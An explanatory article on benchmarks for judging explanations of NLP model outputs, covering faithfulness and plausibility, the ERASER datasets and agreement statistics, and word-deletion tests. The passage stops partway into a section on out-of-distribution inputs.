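# Benchmarks for Evaluating Explanations in Natural Language Processing

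## What a benchmark for explanations measures

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its programs translate, answer questions, sort reviews or summarise medical records. Most of them are now language models, large neural networks that learn from text and whose workings nobody can read as a list of rules. In this field, an explanation is any output offered as the reason for a model's answer. A benchmark for explanations is a standard set of texts, tasks and scoring rules for judging such outputs, so that researchers can compare methods of explanation on equal terms.

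People want reasons because they act on them. A clinician may need to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to find a misleading cue and remove it. US law requires a lender that refuses a loan to state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that both the rule and its purpose require those reasons to match the real basis of the decision.

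### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, labels the one-line film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as "positive". The simplest explanation of that label is a set of words highlighted as evidence, here "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". Such a set is called a rationale. Rationales often come from an attribution method, which scores every word's importance to the answer, for instance by deleting the word and recording how far the model's confidence falls.

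Concept scores describe the text at a higher level than its words. They might assign +0.30 to visual style and +0.15 to humour. The first score means that the model's probability for "positive" would drop by 0.30 if the reviewer had disliked the look of the film and nothing else had changed. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) consider this form especially relevant to decision-makers, who think about a job applicant's experience or gender and rarely about single words in a CV.

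A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer praises the film's looks and its wit." If the model that gave the answer also writes the text, the text is called a self-explanation. A chain of thought consists of the steps a model writes before it answers, such as "Three adjectives describe the film. All three are favourable. Nothing in the line is critical." A model that writes its explanation after the label can fit the text to the label, whereas a chain of thought comes before the label and so can influence it. The model might still have reached the same label from the word "gorgeous" alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a Copenhagen thesis on highlights, free text and chains of thought, Sun (2026) concludes that no single form serves every purpose.

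### What makes an explanation good

Suppose favourable reviews in the classifier's training data happened to use the word "movie" and hostile ones the word "film", and the classifier learned to respond only to "movie". It labels the review correctly, but its decision depends on a word that says nothing about whether the reviewer liked the film.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Here, highlighting "movie" is faithful, but highlighting the three adjectives is not. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, or how well it agrees with the explanations they would give. Highlighting the adjectives is far more plausible than highlighting "movie".

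Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's answers given the explanation. An observer who knows that the classifier responds to "movie" will predict that "a dull, clumsy movie" also comes out positive. But an observer given the false explanation, that the classifier responds to praise, will also guess right most of the time if the new reviews resemble the training data. Simulatability therefore depends heavily on which inputs are used in the test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model doing the predicting, and also uses it to measure usefulness, but it would establish neither on easy test reviews.

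An explanation is useful if it helps somebody do something, such as catch a wrong label. The highlight on "movie" is very useful to a developer who can repair the training data but almost useless to a reader choosing a film. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue for testing a related property, actionability, which is an explanation's ability to help people make informed decisions and take suitable action.

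Plausibility depends on the reader. Technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Expert alignment measures how closely an explanation's claims match what specialists consider relevant to the task. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One explanation cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. The other scores much higher because it cites a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate, which clinicians look for. Neither score shows whether the model used the temperature to make its prediction. In the film example, a critic would accept "witty" as evidence and dismiss "movie", so highlighting "movie" would get no credit even though it is the only faithful highlight.

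### Why faithfulness and plausibility need separate tests

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the best-known argument for keeping these two qualities apart. It describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge trusts the prediction for reasons that played no part in it, which the paper suggests may be the worst case.

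One practical rule is to keep human judgement of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness. Raters can only judge whether an explanation seems sensible to them, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human answer keys introduces the same bias. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should describe a mistake, so a test that rewards good reasons will give it a lower score.

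Jacovi and Goldberg apply the rule to usefulness as well. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. On the film review, it might highlight "witty" for a correct "positive" and the two commas for a mistaken "negative". Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. This example challenges Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, since users could rely on the highlights to decide when to believe the label. The same highlights would not help a developer repair the classifier.

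Tests of faithfulness therefore have to examine the model's behaviour and assume some link between behaviour and reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without endorsing, three such assumptions in the literature: two models give the same answers if and only if they reason alike; a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar; and some parts of an input matter more than others, each contributing independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models that explain themselves. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also keep naming a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed from the text, because it falls back on what it learned in training. The randomness seems the mildest of these problems, since repeated runs can average it out.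 The assumption of independence was already doubtful, because any one of the three adjectives may be enough for a "positive", so the importance of each depends on whether the others are present.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also argue that an explanation loses information because it simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it differs from the model. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

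### Tests with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanations, or students take a test after getting hints from a homework system. The baseline is how much explanations from other people would help.

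Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. A participant might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's label from the film review and its highlights (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the review to turn "positive" into "negative" (counterfactual simulation). Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of people as a proxy for quality, such as one that rewards explanations with fewer parts. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the kind of model or formula being used.

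They asked that the type of test match the claim, and later work shows how easily a test can fail to do so. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on people and did not find that participants' ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them predict the model's outputs. Both measures are human-grounded, but the ratings could not replace the prediction test.

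Language models now do many of the tasks that human participants did in earlier studies. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicts how another model will answer a follow-up question, with and without an explanation of that model's earlier answer. A simple template naming the most influential sentence raised exact-match accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points. When a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence as smoother prose, the gain shrank to about 2 points. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models in place of lay readers of electricity forecasts. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgments, explanations of a kind that had been rated highly for quality never improved accuracy, though they did raise the models' stated confidence. This gives reason to doubt text quality as a measure of usefulness,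 but it is only indirect evidence about people. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, a model reader is a proxy, just as a formula is, and also needs to be validated against people.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a task and a metric that together represent something more general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses this definition in a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. In one of its examples, a set of school word problems, scored by exact match, represents multi-step mathematical reasoning. For explanations, it helps to split the task and metric further.

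| Part | What it does | Example with film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Fix what needs explaining | 200 reviews, each with the classifier's label |
| Permitted form | Limits what a method may submit | Three highlighted words per review |
| Reference answer | Gives the explanation something to match | Words that readers marked as evidence |
| Metric | Turns the comparison into a number | Share of highlighted words that readers also marked |
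| Baseline | Shows what a trivial method would score | Three words picked at random |
| Evidence of validity | Supports the claim made for the score | A separate study in which readers find higher-scoring highlights more convincing |

The score that random selection would get is easy to overlook. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has five words, and readers would probably mark three of them as evidence that the review is positive. Picking three words at random would find 60% of the marked words on average, so a method that scores 65% on such reviews is only slightly better than chance.

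Evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure, is the part most often missing. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered any. The benchmark in the table could support a claim about plausibility but not one about faithfulness, because its reference answers come from readers who have never seen the classifier. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, therefore adds separate measures of faithfulness, computed by deleting words and running the model again.

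### The missing answer key

A sentiment benchmark stores a label such as "positive" with each review and scores a model by comparing its answer with that label. Nobody can observe the true reason for a model's answer, so a benchmark for explanations cannot store it as a label. Toker and colleagues describe the true mechanism as inaccessible in practice, and Sun makes the same point about free-text explanations.

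Anyone with a copy of a model can print every number it computes, but those numbers are not labelled as reasons. Researchers can attach a label and test it by intervening. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed it and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed. But this work takes a lot of human effort for every prompt, and the features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original.

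Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Anthropic in 2026, are a potentially quicker method. One copy of the model turns an activation (the numbers representing the model's internal state at one layer) into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the original activation. Šekrst and Geld object that this checks only whether the description identifies the state. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot. The reported reconstructions capture roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, but this figure doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. The method's developers did corroborate their case studies by other means. After they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steered the model with the difference, it ended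 a rhyming line on "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the state affects the output, but it doesn't make the description a reliable standard for scoring other explanations.

Without an answer key, benchmark designers use substitutes, which can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace this to choices that the definition of faithfulness leaves open: what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The film review shows how this can happen if the classifier does respond to praise. Highlighting "gorgeous" might mean that the word was enough to produce the label, which is true if the classifier labels "gorgeous" alone as positive. It might also mean that the label depended on the word, which is false if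 "witty" and "seductive" would have produced the same label without it. Tests based on these two readings will then disagree even though neither contains an error.

An observer can still learn about a model from its explanation, even when the explanation doesn't give the full reason for the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best performers, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

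### Cohen's kappa and AUROC

Two statistics turn up throughout this field. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers mark which of 100 words count as evidence. Both mark the same 20 words, both leave the same 60 unmarked, and each marks 10 that the other doesn't, so they agree on 80% of the words. Each reader marked 30% of the words, and random marking at that rate would produce an expected agreement of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each reader instead marks just 10 words and they never choose the same one, they still agree on 80% of the words, all of them unmarked, but kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for the evidence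 that people marked in film reviews.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is used for methods that produce scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose readers marked the three adjectives in the review and left "a" and "movie" unmarked, while an attribution method scored "gorgeous" at 0.9, "movie" at 0.6, "witty" at 0.5, "seductive" at 0.4 and "a" at 0.1. Three marked words and two unmarked ones make six pairs. "Gorgeous" outscores both unmarked words, while "witty" and "seductive" outscore "a" but not "movie". Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doubling every score would not change the result, because AUROC depends only on their order. If the classifier is the flawed one that responds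 only to "movie", the method lost points for correctly ranking that word above "witty" and "seductive".

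## Comparing explanations with evidence marked by people

The most direct way to grade a highlight is to compare it with the words a person marked as evidence for the same answer. Researchers have collected such marks since at least 2007, but each group chose its own texts and scoring formulas, which made methods hard to compare. ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020, put seven existing datasets into one format and proposed common scores for them.

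### Seven datasets in one format

Every ERASER item has an input, a correct label and a human rationale, but the tasks otherwise have little in common. In Evidence Inference, the input includes a full article about a clinical trial, and the label states whether a treatment significantly raised, significantly lowered or did not significantly change some outcome. In e-SNLI, the input is just a pair of short sentences. The table gives average lengths in tokens (words or punctuation marks) and the agreement between annotators that DeYoung and colleagues report.

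| Dataset | Task | Tokens per text | Tokens per marked passage | Kappa | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Find a trial's result | 4,761 | 39 | not measured | none |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 110 | 0.618 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 8 | 0.712 | 96 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against Wikipedia | 327 | 31 | 0.854 | 24 |
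| MultiRC | Answer a question that needs several sentences | 303 | 22 | 0.728 | 99 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 | 7 | 0.619 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | Decide how two sentences relate | 16 | 2 | 0.743 | 9,807 |

The length of the marked evidence depended on the task. Statements support or refute a claim in FEVER, so annotators marked whole sentences, as they did in MultiRC. Film reviews often express opinions in short phrases, and annotators marked spans of about eight tokens. BoolQ's evidence is marked by paragraph, partly because its creators had not kept the original versions of the Wikipedia articles, so the ERASER team searched an archived copy for the closest match to each paragraph. The team also dropped FEVER's third label, "not enough information", which has no passage to mark.

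Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, set marking rules that depended on the label. Each item has a premise that entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). Annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise for entailment, and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis, because the researchers wanted to stress that the relation runs one way and to keep annotators from confusing the two sentences.

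That last rule can lower the score of a good explanation. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis mentions a young mother playing with her daughter. The pair is neutral because the woman need not be a mother and the child need not be her daughter. Annotators could mark "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" and "child". A method that highlights all four words captures the mismatch better than the answer key does, yet half of the words it highlights count as wrong.

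### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a review contains the sentence "The film is a slow and deeply boring mess." A reader marks "slow and deeply boring", and a method highlights "and deeply boring mess". Each has chosen four tokens, and they share three. ERASER's measures for this kind of comparison start from four quantities:

- precision = shared tokens / tokens the method chose = 3/4
- recall = shared tokens / tokens the reader marked = 3/4
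- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75
- intersection over union (IoU) = shared tokens / tokens chosen by either = 3/5 = 0.6

Token F1 gives partial credit for every shared token. The IoU measure is stricter about boundaries. It counts a highlighted span as a match only if its IoU with some human span exceeds 0.5, and then computes an F1 from the matched and unmatched spans. The highlight in this example matches because its IoU is 0.6. If it moved one token to the right, to cover "deeply boring mess" and the full stop, the two spans would share two of six tokens, for an IoU of 0.33. Token F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and the span would no longer count as a match.

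Neither measure works directly on the scores of an attribution method, so ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for these. The calculation adds tokens from highest to lowest score and tracks precision as recall rises. In the earlier review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the three adjectives are marked. If a method ranks the words "gorgeous", "movie", "witty", "seductive", "a", precision is 1 at the first adjective, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, for an average of 0.81.

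Unlike AUROC, AUPRC has no fixed value for chance. On long texts, random scores get an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of tokens that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues measured 0.014 for random scores on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. Attention weights, which record how strongly a network draws on each token, scored 0.506 on Evidence Inference, far above chance, and 0.606 on CoS-E, barely above chance.

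The unit people mark, such as words or whole sentences, also affects the results. One of ERASER's baseline systems selects whole sentences and then classifies the text using only those sentences. It reached a token F1 of 0.812 on FEVER but only 0.145 on film reviews, where a system that could choose any words reached 0.285. An average over all seven datasets would therefore be of little use for judging any method.

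### How far the annotators agree

The kappas in the table run from 0.618 to 0.854, which DeYoung and colleagues describe as substantial agreement or better, but they don't all measure the same thing. On BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks, which raises agreement. Movie Reviews had only two annotators, so a majority presumably required both to mark the same text, and each would then have marked almost everything in the majority's selection. This is consistent with the annotators' recall of 0.989 and precision of 0.693 against the majority.

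For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the ERASER team marked some documents themselves and compared their marks with the existing ones. FEVER's agreement score of 0.854 comes from 24 documents. The reported standard deviation across documents is 0.196, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap between FEVER and BoolQ. A bigger concern is that people who design a benchmark may interpret its instructions similarly to each other but differently from everyone else. Nobody measured agreement on Evidence Inference, where the team judged one medically trained annotator per article to be enough.

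### Evidence that people left unmarked

Most annotators stop when they have marked enough to justify the label, so recall against their annotations does not show how much of the evidence a method found. For example, an annotator might mark two of the six harshly critical phrases in a negative review. A method that finds only the same two gets a recall of 1, although it missed four. A method that finds only the other four gets a recall of 0. A method that finds all six also gets a recall of 1, but its precision is only 0.33.

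DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in part of the data. Two English speakers marked 200 film reviews, and four medical professionals marked 125 trial articles, at an average of 31 minutes and $13 per article. Three crowd workers marked each of 199 BoolQ documents. Marking all the evidence raised the share of text marked from 7.45% to 19.10% in the film reviews used for validation, and from 1.38% to 4.47% in Evidence Inference.

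These increases have different causes. In Evidence Inference, the number of marked passages per question rose from about 1.3 to 5, while each passage became slightly shorter, so the original annotators had left out most of the relevant passages. In the film reviews, the number rose from 7.6 to 11.8 per review, and the average passage nearly doubled in length. Some of the increase in the film reviews may just reflect more generous marking, which alone would lower the score of a method tuned to short phrases when it is compared with the new annotations.

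The ERASER team took the existing marks in the remaining four datasets to be more or less exhaustive, but others disagreed. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did not expect FEVER's marks to cover all the evidence. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) made the same objection to e-SNLI, whose guidelines accept an explanation of a neutral or contradictory pair if it gives at least one reason. They concluded that researchers should not rely on a general description of how a dataset was made to guess whether its marks are exhaustive, and that they cannot fairly use incomplete marks to score a method designed to find everything.

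Some labels have no evidence that annotators can mark. WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors, labels each comment as a personal attack or not. A comment gets the "no attack" label because it contains no abuse, so an annotator has nothing to highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that neutral e-SNLI pairs have a similar problem, and that only a written explanation can justify the neutral label. They recommend checking whether highlighting could explain a label before collecting any highlights.

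### Whether human evidence is enough for a model

If human marks are the right standard for judging a model's reasons, the marked words should at least be enough for the model to reach its answer. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets: WikiAttack, a collection of film-review snippets, and four of ERASER's seven. They gave each model only the words people had marked and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer fell. They also deleted the marked words and ran the model on the rest, as in ERASER's faithfulness tests.

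Human marks often did poorly. On five of the six datasets, they preserved the confidence of RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, less well than that of two older and simpler kinds of classifier. Individual failures had quite different causes:

- In a FEVER item about the album *No Way Out*, the annotator marked the release date but left out the album's title. The model's confidence collapsed, and the human rationale was at fault.
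- In a WikiAttack comment containing two insults, the annotator marked one. Deleting it made almost no difference, because the other was still there.
- In an e-SNLI pair, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which plainly contradict each other. RoBERTa did not keep its answer on those words alone. Here the person was right about the text, and the model had not learned the rule.

A fourth failure comes from the measure itself. RoBERTa labels an empty comment as "no attack", so for a polite comment even a rationale with no words in it seems to preserve the model's confidence. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling:

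normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty text) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

Sufficiency here is 1 minus the fall in the model's confidence when it sees only the marked words. Suppose a model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.95 on the whole comment, 0.94 on the marked words and 0.93 on an empty text. The marked words have a sufficiency of 0.99, but the empty text already has 0.98. After rescaling to account for this, the marked words get 0.5. With this correction, the human rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text.

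On MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell when it was given only the human evidence, but its accuracy rose, presumably because the input contained less distracting text. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on marked words alone. Its accuracy on such inputs improved on four of the six datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI. Part of the original failure therefore came from testing a model on fragments after training it on full sentences, rather than from missing evidence. The researchers conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

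### Asking models to mark their own evidence

Carton and colleagues studied classifiers that only give a label. A current language model can also list the words that supported its answer, and these can be compared directly with the words people marked. Brandl and Eberle (2024) made this comparison in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. The updated version of their paper covers four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3, Llama3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each model classified a text and, if its answer was correct, listed the words that were evidence for it.

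Agreement with people depended heavily on the task. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for short English film reviews. Another task was to detect the International Labour Organization's signs of forced labour in news articles averaging 945 tokens. There, kappa reached 0.48 for excessive overtime, which is indicated by words such as "hours" and "day", but only 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which articles tend to describe in general terms.

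The lowest scores overall came from checking climate claims against statements from Wikipedia. Gemma3 reached 0.24 and the other models 0.12 to 0.18. Brandl and Eberle recruited three annotators to mark 520 statements for this task, and the annotators' pairwise agreement averaged only 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or starting date given. Gemma3's score looks much less poor when compared with the agreement between annotators.

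Mistral classified the Danish and Italian versions of some film reviews almost as well as the English ones, but its agreement with native speakers' marks fell to 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian. Agreement was not closely tied to accuracy on the forced-labour articles either, where Gemma3 was the weakest classifier on average but still among the closest to the human marks. The researchers requested evidence only after correct answers, so these figures don't show how models explain their mistakes.

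Brandl and Eberle also masked words in the input. Masking the words that models had chosen affected the answer at least as strongly as masking the words people had chosen, especially among the first tenth of tokens masked. The effect was strongest when the researchers first sorted the chosen words by how much masking each one mattered. It was weaker when they masked the words in random order, so the lists contained influential words but did not show which ones they were. Attribution methods often pointed to other tokens, such as the marker that opens the input, a news agency's name or a date, which don't count as correct when scored against human annotations.

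### When annotators mark different words

Using a single answer key requires deciding what to do when annotators disagree. In HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and marked the words responsible for their label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 on the marked words, on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The figure was 0.62 for a set of Brazilian Portuguese comments with two expert annotators.

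For one post about immigration, which of two models scores higher depends on how the annotators' marks are combined. The three annotators marked six, eight and five words. Four words were marked by all three, six by at least two, and nine by at least one. Muscato and colleagues trained two versions of one model. On this post, the first highlighted exactly the six words marked by a majority, and the second highlighted all nine. Measured against the majority's words, the first has a token F1 of 1 and the second 0.8. Measured against all nine words, the scores are reversed.

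Published work uses both kinds of key, and others. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses two versions of HateXplain, one with the union of the marks and one with only the words that all annotators marked. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the union for HateXplain and BullySent, a set of about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. Scores from such papers cannot be compared unless the keys match, even when the dataset has the same name. Muscato and colleagues favour "soft" keys, which give a word more weight the more annotators marked it. Soft keys avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but they need several annotators per text, and most older datasets offer only one set of marks.

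Much of the recent growth has been in languages other than English. When Wiegreffe and Marasović surveyed the field in 2021, they knew of only one non-English explanation dataset. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual benchmark on hate speech and moral reasoning, lists datasets with human rationales in Vietnamese, Persian and Brazilian Portuguese, and in posts that mix English with Tamil or Kannada. Older English datasets are still heavily used, sometimes in translation. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) uses machine translations of the test items from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali.

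*Learning to Explain* (2026) replaces the annotators with a language model. It compares several models' highlights with HateXplain's human marks, then uses a language model to mark the evidence in two datasets that had none, keeping only the items that the model labelled correctly. This is cheap and may be fine for training data. The result would be questionable as an answer key, because it leaves out the texts the model mislabelled, and a high score would show agreement with a language model rather than with people.

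### Agreement as a goal in its own right

Human marks can still be a useful standard, since Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies only to tests of faithfulness. Plausibility can matter by itself. For example, a reader checking a claim needs the sentence that settles it, and a FEVER highlight is useful for this whether or not the model relied on it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that a model that writes convincing reasons deserves credit for producing them, because reasons have a social and communicative use, but that they are not evidence that the model has explained its decision.

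Overlap with one person's highlight is an imperfect measure even of plausibility. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that several different highlights can justify the same label, so a convincing one may lose points for differing from the reference. Carton and colleagues' results suggest that this is especially likely in film reviews, where they found that deleting human-marked words at random did little harm because the remaining marked words were largely redundant with them. Collecting several rationales per text helps, as does asking readers directly whether a highlight convinces them.

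Explanations that agree more with human marks are sometimes, but not always, more faithful, meaning that they describe the model more accurately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports both outcomes from tests in which models edited a text so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits fell more often on words that people had marked, so agreement and faithfulness rose together. But when the prompt guided a model with a rationale, its edits moved closer to the human marks and changed its answer less often.

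## Removing words to see whether the model used them

DeYoung and colleagues built two word-deletion tests into ERASER to find out what the model itself relied on, since human annotations record what readers accept as evidence. Both tests are still widely used, although later work has found serious faults in them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an attribution method highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures whether the rationale covers everything the model relied on. The tester deletes the highlighted words, runs the classifier on the rest and records how far the probability falls. Sufficiency measures whether the rationale is enough for the prediction, so the tester repeats the test with only the highlighted words.

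- comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the rationale
- sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

"Confidence" always means the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the classifier's confidence is 0.78 on the full text and 0.72 on the rationale "gorgeous seductive" alone, sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06, which is good. If its confidence is 0.74 on the remaining words, "a witty movie", comprehensiveness is only 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04, because "witty" can support the label without the other two adjectives. Adding "witty" to the rationale leaves only "a movie". If confidence on those words is 0.52, comprehensiveness rises to 0.26.

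Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use the same form as Carton and colleagues, 1 minus the fall in confidence, so higher sufficiency is better. A sufficiency of 0.05 is very poor in their version but excellent in ERASER, where lower is better. Sun uses labels instead of confidence, giving a rationale a point for sufficiency if the model predicts the same label from the rationale alone, and a point for comprehensiveness if the label changes when the rationale is removed. Higher is better for both. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good.

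### Averaging over rationale lengths

A method could get perfect sufficiency by highlighting the entire text, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. Attribution methods score every word but don't set a cutoff. One solution in ERASER is to take as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, which DeYoung and colleagues call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If deleting these shares of a review lowers confidence by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.48, the average is 0.25. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% instead. Leaving out the shortest rationales would usually raise comprehensiveness, so its figures are not comparable with ERASER's.

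DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the tokens, and some of their results are hard to interpret without this baseline. In the table, "attention" means ranking tokens by attention weight. LIME is an attribution method that deletes words from many copies of a text and fits a weighted sum to the model's answers.

| Dataset | Score | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
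| Movie Reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Movie Reviews | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| FEVER | Sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention was no better than random on FEVER, and its sufficiency on e-SNLI was worse than random. LIME did best throughout, but it has an advantage because it finds important words by deleting words, which is also how the test checks them. On film reviews, LIME did better on both deletion tests, but attention agreed more closely with human annotations (an AUPRC of 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME).

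Comparing models is harder than comparing methods, because even a perfect explanation can get different scores on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that add up four weighted features. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Deleting features in the correct order lowers the first model's output by 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in total, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. Both rankings are correct, and the second scores higher only because its model depends on fewer features.

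Real language models vary even more. On one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness that any ordering of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared models on unadjusted scores. They propose rescaling each score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the lowest possible score is 0, a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0.83 for the first model and 0.31 for the second. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words, so the researchers use an approximate search for longer ones. Rescaling shows how close an explanation comes to the best possible result on a deletion test, but does not make the test itself more reliable.

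### Texts unlike the training data

The classifier's confidence can fall because the deleted words mattered or because the remaining text is broken. No critic would write "gorgeous seductive" as a review, and the classifier probably wasn't trained on anything like it. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the training data.

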